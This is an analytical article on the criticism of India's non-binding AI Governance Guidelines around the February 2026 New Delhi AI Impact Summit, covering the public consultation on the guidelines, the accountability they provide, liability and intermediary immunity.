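# Criticism of India's AI Governance Guidelines after the February 2026 AI Impact Summit

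## The guidelines, the summit and the critics

The India AI Governance Guidelines are India's national framework for developing and using artificial intelligence (AI). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published them on 5 November 2025. They are not legally binding, so no authority can penalise a company merely for ignoring them. The government presented them again in February 2026, when New Delhi hosted the India AI Impact Summit. Commentators and human rights organisations then criticised both the guidelines and the summit, partly for the lack of rules that a court could enforce. The government has since moved some way towards a law. On 8 October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible for MeitY, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. It was still outstanding on 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments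 in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

### What the guidelines contain

Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras chaired the drafting committee. MeitY (2025) lists ten other members: five officials, two fellows of the government think tank NITI Aayog, a researcher at Microsoft, a partner in the law firm Trilegal and a co-founder of the iSPIRT Foundation, a think tank for the Indian software industry. Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, unveiled the guidelines under the IndiaAI Mission, the programme that has funded computing power, data, models and training for AI since March 2024.

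The committee concluded in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* that, at this stage, "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed", because existing statutes already cover many of the risks. For example, the Information Technology Act and the criminal code cover deepfakes that impersonate someone, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act) covers training a model on personal data without consent. According to Mondaq's *Marking the Beginning*, a legal commentary, the guidelines create no new penalties or offences. Someone harmed by an AI system must rely on existing law, such as criminal law for fraud or consumer law for an unfair trade practice.

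The committee expected that some voluntary measures might become mandatory as the industry matures, with sectoral regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) enforcing them. Its action plan includes new laws among its long-term steps.

The document has four parts. Part 1 gives seven principles, which the committee called sutras, a Sanskrit word for aphorisms. An RBI panel had written them in August 2025 for the financial sector, and the committee adapted them for use everywhere else:

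1. Trust is the Foundation: without trust in the technology, in the firms that build it and in those who supervise them, adoption will stall.
2. People First: humans should oversee AI systems and, as far as possible, keep final control over them.
3. Innovation over Restraint: "all other things being equal", responsible innovation comes before caution.
4. Fairness and Equity: developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate, including against marginalised communities.
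5. Accountability: responsibility should follow the function an actor performs, the risk of harm and the diligence expected of it.
6. Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get explanations they can follow, to the extent technically feasible.
7. Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems should detect anomalies, withstand shocks and use resources sparingly.

Lawyers noticed the third sutra at once. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines With Deliberate Focus On Enabling Innovation* (2025) emphasizes it in its title. Read literally, the sutra is only a tie-breaker, since it applies when other things are equal. It doesn't help a regulator in the more usual case, where a product promises a large benefit and carries a serious risk.

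Part 2 makes recommendations in six areas. Under infrastructure, the committee asked for wider access to data and subsidised processors, and for AI that builds on public digital systems such as the Aadhaar identity scheme. Under capacity building, it recommended training for citizens, small businesses, officials who buy AI systems and police who investigate crimes committed with them. Under policy and regulation, it proposed reviewing existing law and making targeted amendments, for example to copyright and the legal classification of digital platforms. For risk mitigation, it proposed starting with a risk assessment framework based on evidence of harm in India. Companies would add voluntary measures, supported by a "techno-legal" approach in which engineers build legal requirements into a system so that it enforces them automatically. Under accountability, the committee recommended graded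 liability, which varies with an actor's function, the level of risk and the care the actor took. Under institutions, it recommended an inter-ministry AI Governance Group to coordinate policy, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise the group, and an AI Safety Institute for research, testing and draft standards.

The committee sorted this work by urgency in Part 3. The short-term tasks are new institutions, voluntary commitments and clear liability regimes. The medium-term tasks are common standards, amended laws, a system for recording AI incidents and pilot "sandboxes", in which firms may test new technology with limited legal immunity. In Part 4 the committee advised companies to obey Indian law, adopt voluntary codes, publish transparency reports and give people a way to complain. It advised regulators to deal with real harms but avoid compliance-heavy regimes.

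### The summit

The summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026 at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. It was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris, and the first held in the Global South. Nidhi Singh (2026), in the Carnegie India collection *For People, Planet, and Progress*, described how the summits' focus shifted from the existential risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, to the practical impact of AI. Some critics see that shift as a loss.

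More than 100 countries took part in the summit's seven working groups, according to *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a briefing from the government's Press Information Bureau. The organisers called the groups chakras and gave the summit three sutras: People, Planet and Progress. These were themes for international cooperation, separate from the seven sutras in the guidelines. Fortune reported that the summit closed with a New Delhi Declaration.

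### Two articles and their authors

Nandita Haksar, a human rights lawyer and author, wrote *Is India ready for AI?* for National Herald after the summit. It is the angrier of the two articles most directly concerned with the guidelines. Haksar has brought human rights cases before the Supreme Court and, according to her author's note, has studied the effects of AI in India for several years, especially in the car industry. National Herald has long-standing links with the opposition Congress party. Jawaharlal Nehru founded it in 1938, and a company belonging to Sonia and Rahul Gandhi controls it today. These links are slightly relevant because Haksar also writes about a quarrel between Congress and the governing BJP over a protest at the summit, but they have no bearing on whether her description of the guidelines is accurate.

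Her main complaint is that the government should have built a robust legal framework for AI before encouraging large technology companies to invest and to use Indian data centres. She doubts that large corporations will regulate themselves, especially in India, where she thinks legislators, civil society, the press and the courts are not equipped to make them. She also objects that the public has heard little about what the AI Governance Group will do or how it will answer to Parliament.

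In part of the article, Haksar criticized the press, which in her view spent the week covering traffic jams and a Chinese robot dog that a Galgotias University representative had presented as the university's own. The crowds worried her too. Prime Minister Modi (2026) wrote warmly in *Shaping a Human-Centric Future for AI* about the thousands of young people in the exhibition halls, but Haksar saw them as a generation that was in awe of AI and had never heard the case against the companies selling it.

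Haksar cites a *Times of India* report on OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of a concrete harm. Given two invented names and a list of professions, the model matched the upper-caste surname with scientist, dentist and financial analyst, and the Dalit surname with manual scavenger, plumber and construction worker. She asks how AI governance will deal with such cases. The fourth sutra addresses them, but only as advice to developers.

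The news site The Federal takes a cooler tone in *India's AI governance guidelines promise ambitious vision, but uneven road ahead*, an analysis published after the summit's declaration came out. More than half of it is summary and comparison with other countries. The Federal calls the direction of the guidelines sound but lists five "discordant notes".

The Federal argues that a framework that puts people first should have started with public debate, and that the preparatory papers did not. It also notes that the guidelines rely on the DPDP Act and the IT Rules, the 2021 rules on online platforms, both of which opponents have challenged in the Supreme Court on grounds that include privacy and the suppression of dissent. It warns that the government's invitation to foreign companies to open data centres could leave India dependent on their technology and strain its energy and water supplies.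 IndiGo, an airline that carries 65 per cent of India's air passengers, grounded more than 5,000 flights in December 2025 when it had to comply with duty-hour rules first notified in January 2024, and the site fears that a dominant AI company could defy a regulator in the same way. Finally, it questions whether India can shape AI governance without being a major producer of AI.

Ashish Tulsankar, an AI entrepreneur, told The Federal he was "mildly hopeful". He expected serious companies to treat the guidelines as a design specification, and many smaller organisations, short of staff and money, to do little "until something forces them to". Haksar has little faith in self-regulation by anyone, whereas The Federal mostly objects to the conditions in which the guidelines have to work.

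### Other critics, and the four charges

Amnesty International, the Internet Freedom Foundation (an Indian digital rights group) and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate also voiced criticism, mostly of the summit and the state's own use of AI. In *Global/India* (2026), Amnesty International called on states to adopt "binding guardrails" with clear prohibitions. JURIST's legal news report *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) lists Amnesty's examples as predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare administration. Apar Gupta, the Internet Freedom Foundation's founding director, told the German broadcaster DW that the summit's design "treats global tech companies as equals to national governments".

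The foundation had already published a joint report with the other group on 11 February. Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Enabled Hate and Repression as India Hosts AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), which announced the report, contrasts official language about AI with hate, surveillance and discrimination against minorities. Madhyamam's *Proposed AI framework may entrench bias against minorities, groups caution* (2026) relates the report most closely to the guidelines. It describes the two groups' warning that, without binding safeguards, India's governance framework may disproportionately harm religious, caste and sexual minorities.

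Together, the critics make four charges. The government gave the public too little say in the guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, and the existing laws they rely on are in dispute. India lacks the computing power, energy and regulatory capacity that the plan needs. At the summit, the government put AI for development ahead of AI safety.

### The date of publication

Both articles also get a basic fact wrong. Haksar has the government releasing the guidelines at the summit; The Federal has it issuing them on 15 February 2026, the day before the summit opened. The actual order of events was this:

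| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 January 2025 | A first committee's draft report appears, and MeitY opens it for public comment |
| July 2025 | MeitY forms a new drafting committee |
| August 2025 | The RBI panel publishes its seven sutras |
| 5 November 2025 | MeitY publishes the guidelines |
| 15 February 2026 | The government's press office issues a backgrounder on them |
| 16–20 February 2026 | The summit takes place |

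The ministry's press release confirms that India released the guidelines in November, and DW reported on 11 November that they had been unveiled the week before. The first hostile review appeared in Tech Policy Press by 21 November. *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing* called the guidelines "light on details".

The government made the mistake easy to make. The Press Information Bureau's backgrounder of 15 February, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), has the same title as the guidelines and describes them as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026". The only sign of the November date is in the web address of the first reference, which links to the original document. A week earlier, the same office had described the guidelines as already in existence.

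Both critics evidently worked from the backgrounder. Haksar's quotation about "establishing new institutions" joins two of its sentences. The Federal quotes the second sutra as a promise to "strengthen human agency and reflect societal values", but that is the press office's paraphrase. The committee had written of empowering individuals and reflecting "the value systems of the people". The backgrounder gives no sign of a revised framework. It has the same four parts, the same sutras and the same areas of recommendation. It adds newer figures (more than 9,500 datasets on the government's data platform, against 1,500 in August 2025) and a reference to the latest changes in the IT Rules.

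The error most weakens The Federal's argument about consultation. The site traces the guidelines to the RBI's principles and then to a paper of 23 January 2026 from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, and finds no public debate before either. But the guidelines date from November 2025, before that paper, and the site leaves out the January 2025 draft, which was open to public comment. Critics can still call that consultation inadequate, but they have to base their case on what happened in 2025.

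The Federal makes a smaller error in counting the February 2026 amendment to the IT Rules, on AI-generated content, as part of the backbone of the guidelines. The press office added the amendment, and the drafting committee could not have relied on it because it was still three months away.

Haksar's complaint about public ignorance, on the other hand, is stronger with the correct date. The guidelines had been public for fifteen weeks when the summit closed, which makes it more surprising that few people could explain the AI Governance Group than if they had appeared during the summit. The objections about voluntary compliance and India's shortage of computing power and energy do not depend on the date.

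## Did the public have a say in the guidelines?

The Federal complained that "none of the preparatory works preceded public debate or consultations", evidently meaning that no debate or consultation came before them. In National Herald, Haksar complained of "no transparency in the process of setting up the framework". These are separate charges, because a ministry can invite comments from anyone and then decide in private, which would answer The Federal's complaint but not Haksar's.

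The word "consultation" can mean at least five things, and governments often do some of them and skip the rest:

1. Notice: the government publishes a draft before it decides.
2. Comment: people get enough time and a practical way to respond.
3. Publication: everyone can read the responses.
4. Reasons: the government explains which suggestions it accepted and which it rejected.
5. Seats: people whom the policy affects, or their representatives, join the bodies that write it and carry it out.

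### The January 2025 draft

In 2023 the government set up an advisory group on AI under Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee on AI governance followed on 9 November, headed by Ravindran, according to *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) from USISPF, a US–India business forum. Access Now (2025), an international digital rights organisation, took part in MeitY's roundtable on AI safety on 7 October 2024, so at least one rights group had met the ministry three months before the draft appeared.

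MeitY published the subcommittee's report on 6 January 2025, ten months before the final guidelines. It was a full draft, with principles, recommendations and a review of gaps in existing law. Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report* described the subcommittee's proposal for a permanent Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee. A technical secretariat inside MeitY would advise the committee, run a database of AI incidents and press companies to make voluntary commitments on transparency.

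The ministry first asked for comments by 27 January. Three days before that deadline, Nagar (2025), in *MeitY extends deadline for public comments*, reported that the ministry had extended it by a month, to 27 February, because stakeholders had asked for more time. The public had 52 days in all, but for the first 18, anyone planning a response had to assume they had only three weeks.

The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025) made the most detailed objections to this process. It called the original 20-day window far too short and credited the extension to pressure from itself and other civil society groups. It also objected that MeitY took comments only through an online form and worked only from English-language documents. In its view, this excluded marginalised communities, smaller businesses and people who do not speak English. The foundation wanted consultation in several languages, public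 hearings and more time, and cited the government's 2014 Pre-legislative Consultation Policy in support.

That policy covers draft laws, and the guidelines are advice, so the foundation had a stronger case for asking for good practice than it would have had for alleging a breach. But its point about language is hard to dismiss. When MeitY announced the finished guidelines in November, the press release was available in Hindi, Urdu, Marathi, Tamil and Malayalam, so the government could also have translated a summary of the draft.

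Most of the people who wrote about the draft were professionals. The law firm Fox Mandal summarised it for clients, and Independent Directors Databank (2025) explained it to company directors. Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, found many of the draft's suggestions laudable. The Federal could fairly say that this falls short of a public debate, but it is still a consultation.

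### Who replied, and what became of the replies

The government has given two very different figures for the public response to its consultation on the guidelines. On 19 March 2025, Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, told the lower house of Parliament that the consultation was complete and had produced "more than 100 suggestions" (Nagar, 2025, *Public consultation on ‘AI Governance Guidelines Development’ completed, over 100 suggestions received*). In the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the drafting committee put the total at more than 2,500 submissions.

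The gap may exist because the two counts use different units. MeitY asked people to comment under the headings of the draft, and a hundred respondents who each made 25 points would produce 2,500 entries. This is a guess, since the committee gave no breakdown that would settle it. Late submissions probably don't explain the gap, because the comment window had closed almost three weeks before Prasada spoke. "More than 100" is technically true of 2,500, but few ministers would understate the response to a consultation by that much.

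The committee listed the kinds of respondents: government bodies, academic institutions, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. Civil society organisations are not on the list, although at least three responded: the Internet Freedom Foundation, Access Now and the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation. The committee may have counted them as think tanks.

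The ministry does not appear to have published the submissions. The consultation page on IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, gives the consultation's purpose and closing date but includes no responses. The Internet Freedom Foundation had asked for all submissions to be published and for a chance to reply to other people's comments.

Some respondents posted their own comments. *Submission of Comments from Public on the Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), by law students and their professor at NLIU Bhopal's Cell for Law and Technology, is a long table of suggestions dated the last day of the comment period. *Comment on Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), by the law school at Dhirubhai Ambani University and the Swiss organisation RegHorizon, asks for clearer procedures for reporting AI incidents, among other things.

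Even these few documents include two separate objections to the same terminology. The subcommittee had divided the life of an AI system into development, deployment and "diffusion". The students objected that diffusion is already the name of a machine learning technique. The Centre for Internet & Society objected that it had not seen the three terms in any major publication on the AI life cycle. With the whole set of submissions, readers could find out how common each objection was and whether companies had asked for the changes that the government later made.

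The ministry may routinely keep consultation responses confidential. It said it would do so when it consulted on amendments to the IT Rules in 2026, according to The Tribune's *Govt extends deadline for feedback on draft amendments to IT Rules*. Confidentiality may encourage companies to write more frankly about their products, but a ministry can remove trade secrets from a response and publish the rest.

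### The committee that rewrote the draft

In July 2025 MeitY formed a new committee to review the comments and write the final text. An annexe to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* gives these members and affiliations:

| Member | Affiliation |
|---|---|
| Balaraman Ravindran (chair) | Indian Institute of Technology Madras |
| Abhishek Singh | MeitY |
| Debjani Ghosh | NITI Aayog |
| Kalika Bali | IndiaAI (adviser on safe and trusted AI) |
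| Rahul Matthan | Trilegal |
| Amlan Mohanty | NITI Aayog (non-resident fellow) |
| Sharad Sharma | iSPIRT |
| Kavita Bhatia | MeitY and IndiaAI Mission |
| Abhishek Aggarwal | MeitY |
| Avinash Agarwal | Department of Telecommunications |
| Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan (lead writer) | IndiaAI |

Ravindran, Ghosh and Sharma had also sat on the subcommittee behind the January draft, so they were reviewing criticism of their own work. That gave the committee continuity but made it less independent. None of the members' affiliations is with a rights group, a consumer organisation or a trade union.

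The entry for Bali is incomplete. MeitY's press release of the same day described her as a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research India. She may well have held both positions, but someone who read only the guidelines would not learn that one of the authors worked for a large AI company. The Centre for Internet & Society had warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant for it. For the proposed technical secretariat, it recommended a cap on the share of industry representatives and full disclosure of experts' affiliations.

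The annexe also sets out the terms of reference, which leaned towards industry. The committee was to recommend a framework that promotes innovation and adoption while mitigating risks, and to offer practical guidelines that would make it easier to do business and make Indian firms more competitive. The terms mention principles for regulators and a foundation of trust, but they contain no instruction to hear from people whom AI systems have harmed.

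### From eight principles to seven

The committee changed the draft substantially. LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), a news report from launch day, calls the result "a significantly changed revision". The most important changes were to the principles.

The January draft had eight:

- transparency
- accountability
- safety, reliability and robustness
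- privacy and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- human-centred values and "do no harm"
- inclusive and sustainable innovation
- digital-by-design governance

The subcommittee had drawn on the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The drafting committee replaced these principles with the seven sutras from the Reserve Bank's FREE-AI committee. Matthan, who served on both committees, wrote that the decision was unanimous and welcomed the sutras' "pro-innovation tilt".

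The two lists overlap a good deal. Both include accountability, fairness and safety, and "Understandable by Design" covers much of what the subcommittee had called transparency. Privacy no longer appears in the headings. "Innovation over Restraint" had no real equivalent in January, because the subcommittee had asked for innovation to be inclusive and sustainable but had not ranked it above caution.

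The purpose of regulation changed too. According to Fox Mandal, the subcommittee had wanted harm mitigation to be the core regulatory principle. It even treated support for innovation as a way to reduce harm, reasoning that unclear law can stop people from innovating. By November the committee presented innovation as a goal in its own right. Ravindran told reporters that the committee had avoided the word "regulation" because "we don't want it to be viewed as something that throttles AI adoption", LexisNexis reported.

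Some of this was consistent with what respondents had asked for. Access Now had suggested that the draft add positive goals, such as stronger rights and more opportunities for innovation, to its focus on preventing harm.

The final text is more careful about deepfakes than the draft, and critics may have had some influence. The subcommittee had discussed tracing content back to its source. Access Now urged the ministry not to require this of end-to-end encrypted services, because they would have to redesign their systems and could no longer offer the same privacy. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* still support watermarks and other identifiers, but also call for an examination of the privacy risks and of how easily people can evade such tools. The Internet Freedom Foundation acknowledged the improvement in its review of the final text, which appeared in The Wire's *Green Light for AI,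 Orange for Rights*.

Nobody outside the committee can say whether the comments caused the change, because the committee did not publish its reasons. None of the guidelines' six annexes, which cover subjects such as existing laws and technical standards, lists objections and answers. The Bhopal students, for example, complained that the subcommittee had confused transparency with explainability, meaning the ability to give reasons for a particular decision. The final glossary defines the two terms separately. The students may have persuaded the committee, or the committee may have needed the definitions because the Reserve Bank's principles include one on understandable systems.

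Most of the Internet Freedom Foundation's larger requests failed. In its submission, it had asked the government to ground AI policy in the constitutional rights to equality, free expression, and life and personal liberty. It also wanted independent audits, stricter treatment of high-risk systems, and protection for gig workers whose tasks and pay depend on algorithms. The foundation wrote in The Wire that many of its key requests remained open. This doesn't prove that the consultation was a sham, since a government may listen to a proposal and still reject it. Published reasons would have shown the foundation whether the committee had weighed its arguments.

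### No second round

The government did not put the new text out for comment. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released AI governance guidelines* lists a single consultation, from January to February 2025, followed by adoption in November.

The FREE-AI committee published its sutras in August 2025, more than five months after MeitY stopped taking comments. No one who replied to the January draft could have known that "Innovation over Restraint" would become a national principle. Two respondents had already asked for further consultation. Access Now wanted a wider range of people involved in any step to modify or finalise the principles, and the Centre for Internet & Society hoped for more opportunities to comment on the document.

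MeitY could easily have arranged a second round of consultation by publishing the document as a revised draft. According to Matthan, it contained a committee's recommendations, which the government still had to review before deciding how to implement them. MeitY instead released it as India's guidelines.

The ministry's best defence is that the guidelines are not binding, and that it consults separately on rules that are. LexisNexis noted that when the ministry launched the guidelines, it was already taking comments on an amendment to the IT Rules that would require labels on AI-generated content. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who feared new legal duties without warning. It is less convincing about the principles, because the committee meant them to guide later rules, and people commenting on a labelling requirement cannot reopen the question of whether innovation should come before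 caution.

### Seats for those affected

The Centre for Internet & Society had asked for civil society members in the technical secretariat. The drafting committee dropped the secretariat and proposed other bodies. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* describe an AI Governance Group of ministries, regulators and government advisory bodies, under the Principal Scientific Adviser, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee of a few specialists in technology, law, public administration and national security. The drafting committee also proposed a panel on how to authenticate content, with members from government, industry, academia and standards bodies, but again not from civil society.

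The proposals allow the government to appoint a campaigner or a representative of, say, welfare claimants, but don't require it to. The foundation objected in The Wire that the design has no structured representation for civil society or affected communities. The first appointments did little to address that objection. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, names three industry bodies on the expert committee, for software companies, data security and hardware manufacturers, and two academics, one of them Ravindran. The secretary of MeitY chairs the committee.

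### What remains of the charge

The Federal looked for public consultation in the wrong documents. The Principal Scientific Adviser's paper on the techno-legal approach came out in January 2026, too late to shape the guidelines, so whether anyone consulted the public about it is irrelevant here. The Reserve Bank's principles did become the basis of the guidelines, but even a thorough consultation with banks and their customers would not have covered AI in policing, hiring or schools.

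The government's account of the consultation is accurate but understates how much the draft changed. At the launch Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who runs the IndiaAI Mission, said that one committee had written a draft and opened it to the public, and that a second had reviewed the comments and "refined" the text. The second committee had in fact replaced the draft's principles. Singh called the response "a clear sign of strong engagement across sectors", according to the MeitY release. In December 2025 Prasada told the upper house that the government's AI strategy followed extensive consultation with stakeholders, according to Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*. Sood went further in his preface and called the approach "consensus-driven", which is hard to reconcile with the objections of the groups that took part.

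The Federal's charge is false as written, because MeitY published a draft, accepted comments for 52 days and appointed a committee to review them. Haksar's charge is too sweeping, because anyone can look up the draft, the committee's members and their instructions. But she has a point about the months between February and November 2025, when the committee replaced one set of principles with another without publishing its reasons or the comments it had received. The public could not comment on the new set. MeitY could avoid repeating this with the consultation paper that it promised in October 2026 if it publishes the responses and its answers to them before it settles on a law.

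## Accountability without a binding AI law

Even a perfect consultation would have left the critics with their larger complaint, which is that nobody has to follow the guidelines. Accountability in the full sense has five parts:

1. Duty: a rule requires or forbids something.
2. Duty-holder: a particular person or company owes that duty.
3. Authority: a regulator, the police or a court can investigate and demand evidence.
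4. Sanction: whoever breaks the rule pays a price, such as a fine or the loss of a licence.
5. Remedy: the person harmed gets compensation, a correction or a new decision.

Governments often supply only some elements of accountability. A regulator that fines a company and keeps the money imposes a sanction but provides no remedy. A company's complaints desk may offer a remedy, but if the company ignores a complaint, the customer has nowhere else to take it.

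Haksar argues in National Herald that the government should have built a legal framework before it courted investment. She reasons that the guidelines bind no one, that large companies will not regulate themselves, and that India's legislators, civil society, press and courts are not equipped to make them do so.

The guidelines are non-binding. The drafting committee itself listed "lack of legal enforceability" among the essential features of voluntary measures. But companies still have to obey other Indian laws.

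Companies sometimes act without being legally required to. Singal (2026) gathered examples from Indian firms in *How India is trying to balance innovation and safety*, two months after the guidelines came out. Tech Mahindra, an IT services company, described building logging and human oversight into its AI platforms. Gnani.ai, which makes Indian-language models, said it was working on safety tests and a grievance channel. These are the companies' own accounts of their plans, and Tech Mahindra specifically mentioned banking and healthcare, where its customers must already satisfy regulators.

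Malhotra (2025), a researcher at the Digital Futures Lab in Goa, is more doubtful in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*. Malhotra cites a 2024 assessment of AI companies' voluntary pledges to the White House. The companies had done more red-teaming (attacking their own systems to find flaws) and more watermarking, but had not improved consumer protection or stopped the use of personal data without consent. Malhotra adds that voluntary commitments work best in a competitive market, where customers can leave a careless company. India's competition authority has found that a few large firms dominate several levels of the country's AI industry.

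Malhotra's Indian examples of failed self-regulation are less convincing. They are the corrupt Medical Council of India, the accounting fraud at the software company Satyam and the bank fraud linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi. Binding rules already applied in all three cases, since the council had statutory powers, Satyam was a listed company, and the bank in the Modi case was state-owned. The examples better support Haksar's claim that Indian institutions are weak.

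That claim also counts against Haksar's own conclusion. If the courts and Parliament cannot hold companies to existing law, they may do no better with a new one. The best answer, which Haksar needs but doesn't give, is that a good statute makes enforcement easier by requiring companies to keep records, funding a regulator to read them or making companies prove that they took care.

### What the guidelines offer instead

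Since nobody can enforce a voluntary measure, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* propose other ways to put pressure on companies. Firms would publish transparency reports with the results of red-teaming and impact assessments, certify their own compliance, and write their commitments into their terms of service. Competitors and civil society would watch for violations, and regulators and parliamentary bodies would question firms at hearings. The guidelines also propose rewards, including access to regulatory sandboxes, government endorsement, free toolkits and venture capital for responsible firms.

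Most of this depends on reputation, and outsiders can damage a company's reputation only if they can see what it has done. The committee would let companies send reports with sensitive or proprietary content to regulators in confidence. That protects trade secrets, but rivals and campaign groups could not use those reports to monitor the companies. The committee also described self-certification as firms validating their results "through auditors or standards bodies", which is a form of outside certification. It did not say who would qualify as an auditor. Malhotra wants clear audit rules and independent oversight of the auditors.

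Subeer Sehgal of Fractal, a data analytics company, told Singal that safety testing and audits would raise costs, though he expected subsidised computing to offset some of the increase. Under a voluntary scheme, careless companies can avoid these costs and undercut careful ones, which gives responsible firms a financial reason to want a binding minimum.

The committee sometimes used the language of binding rules. In its chapter on accountability, it first wrote that organisations "should establish" grievance channels that are easy to find, available in several languages and safe from retaliation, then ended the chapter with the recommendation "Mandate grievance redressal mechanisms". Elsewhere it wrote of imposing obligations and requiring human oversight. An advisory document cannot do any of this, so the committee was probably advising ministries and regulators to make such rules under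 their existing powers. Until they do, a company can decide whether to have a grievance channel and what it offers. Malhotra objects that the guidelines give no detail on grievance committees, procedures or remedies.

The committee recommended a national database of AI incidents, drawing on smaller databases run by regulators and other authorised bodies. Companies, public bodies and individuals could report incidents. Reports would be confidential and carry no threat of penalties, because the aim is to learn what kinds of harm AI causes in India and how.

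There is a good case for this design, since aviation authorities have long used confidential reporting to learn about near misses that pilots would otherwise hide. But airlines must also report serious accidents, which investigators then examine, while the AI database would rely only on voluntary reports. Malhotra argues that reporting should be mandatory and open to the public. India already has mandatory reporting for cyber incidents. Organisations must report them to CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. The operator of a recruitment tool would therefore have to tell CERT-In if hackers broke into it, but would not have to tell anyone if the tool marked down thousands of applicants because of their caste.

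The committee also defined "incident" in two ways. The main text uses the OECD's definition, which covers any harm resulting from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. The glossary defines an incident as a malfunction, an unintended outcome or unpredictable behaviour. The first definition would cover a deepfake generator that does what a blackmailer asks, but the second probably would not.

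India's AI Governance Guidelines propose graded liability, which ties responsibility to function, risk and the care taken. This is fairer than holding everyone in the supply chain equally responsible, because a small shop that adds a chatbot to its website has much less control over it than the company that trained the model. But the guidelines set no default shares of liability and no standard of care, and they don't say who has to prove what. They leave "clear liability regimes" as a short-term task. In Tech Policy Press, Amber Sinha fairly described the document as "conspicuously light" on accountability and liability.

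The approach also has a weakness that better drafting might not fix. The committee accepted that AI systems are probabilistic and can cause harm "despite reasonable precautions". If liability depends on someone having been careless, a victim may have nobody to claim from when everyone took care. Insurance or a compensation fund could compensate such victims, but the committee recommended neither.

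The committee expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory eventually, but it gave no date, level of harm or rate of adoption that would trigger the change. It also advised regulators, in the meantime, to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they deem them necessary, and to choose the least burdensome instrument that works.

### Section 79 and the immunity of online platforms

One question of liability is already causing legal uncertainty. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act) protects an "intermediary" from liability for other people's content, so a video site is not automatically liable for a defamatory video that a user uploads. The term also covers telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes. An intermediary keeps its immunity only if it exercises due diligence and does not start the transmission, choose the recipient or alter the content.

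The law is much less clear when a chatbot produces the defamatory statement. The stronger argument is that the immunity does not apply, because Section 79 is about third-party content and the user did not write the answer. The company could argue that the user started the process with a prompt and that the chatbot is only a tool, like a word processor. The drafting committee thought that many systems which create or alter content would fall outside the immunity, but it did not say which ones. The answer could differ for a translation tool, a search engine that summarises web pages and a site that hosts other people's models. The committee recommended amending the IT Act to settle how the law classifies AI systems and who is liable for them.

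Even if a company loses its immunity, the person harmed still has to prove defamation, fraud or some other wrong to hold it liable. Being an intermediary also brings duties. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*, a law firm's guide, describes the rules on synthetic audio and video that took effect on 20 February 2026 as India's first binding obligations specific to AI. These rules apply only to intermediaries, so a company that convinced a court it was not one would lose its immunity but might also escape the rules.

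### The government's reply

The government's case begins with India's existing laws. Besides deepfakes and the use of personal data, the committee gave these examples in an annexe: child protection law covers AI-generated sexual images of children, consumer law covers false advertising of an AI service, and securities law covers market manipulation with trading algorithms. The committee thinks the bigger need is for regulators to enforce these laws predictably and on time.

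The government also prefers to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The Reserve Bank understands lending and the medical research council understands clinical trials, so each can judge AI systems in its field better than a general AI regulator could. Voluntary measures would meanwhile provide evidence for later rules.

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, made the political case at the launch, where he described a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation", according to Tech Policy Press. Aryan (2025), in *Centre's primary focus is to ensure AI innovation*, quoted his assurance that if legislation became necessary, "the government will not be found wanting". In The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025), Krishnan said that India already has many laws and that he preferred to avoid a new one "unless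 you absolutely have to". He also said that the government wanted "under no circumstances" to get in the way of innovation, which goes further than the tie-breaker in the third sutra, but added that it would not stand by if AI caused harm.

In a statement published by the Press Information Bureau, Prasada, the junior minister, told the upper house of Parliament on 19 December 2025 that the guidelines create no new statutory mechanisms such as independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies. He said they rely on existing laws and on regulators acting within their own mandates, and that a "horizontal" AI law, one that applies across all sectors, was not required at that stage.

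Some outside commentators found India's approach reasonable. Bhattacharjee, in *India's New AI Guidelines*, saw it as a "third path" between Europe's strict rules and America's fragmented oversight that could suit developing economies. He also thought its flexibility could be a limitation and that much would depend on how the government carried it out.

The reply works well for some harms. Someone who clones a minister's voice to swindle people has committed fraud, and the police can investigate without an AI law. The reply works less well when an ordinary product causes harm that nobody intended. The committee knew there were gaps and called for an urgent review of the law. It gave the example of AI models that read medical scans, which someone could misuse to find out the sex of a foetus for illegal sex selection.

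Prasada was less careful when he told Parliament that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". The guidelines cannot stop anyone from deploying an AI system, and they do not define a high-risk one because the committee left risk classification for later. Similarly, Press Information Bureau (2025) headlined "Do No Harm" as the core principle when Sood launched the guidelines, but the phrase is not one of the seven sutras and creates no duty.

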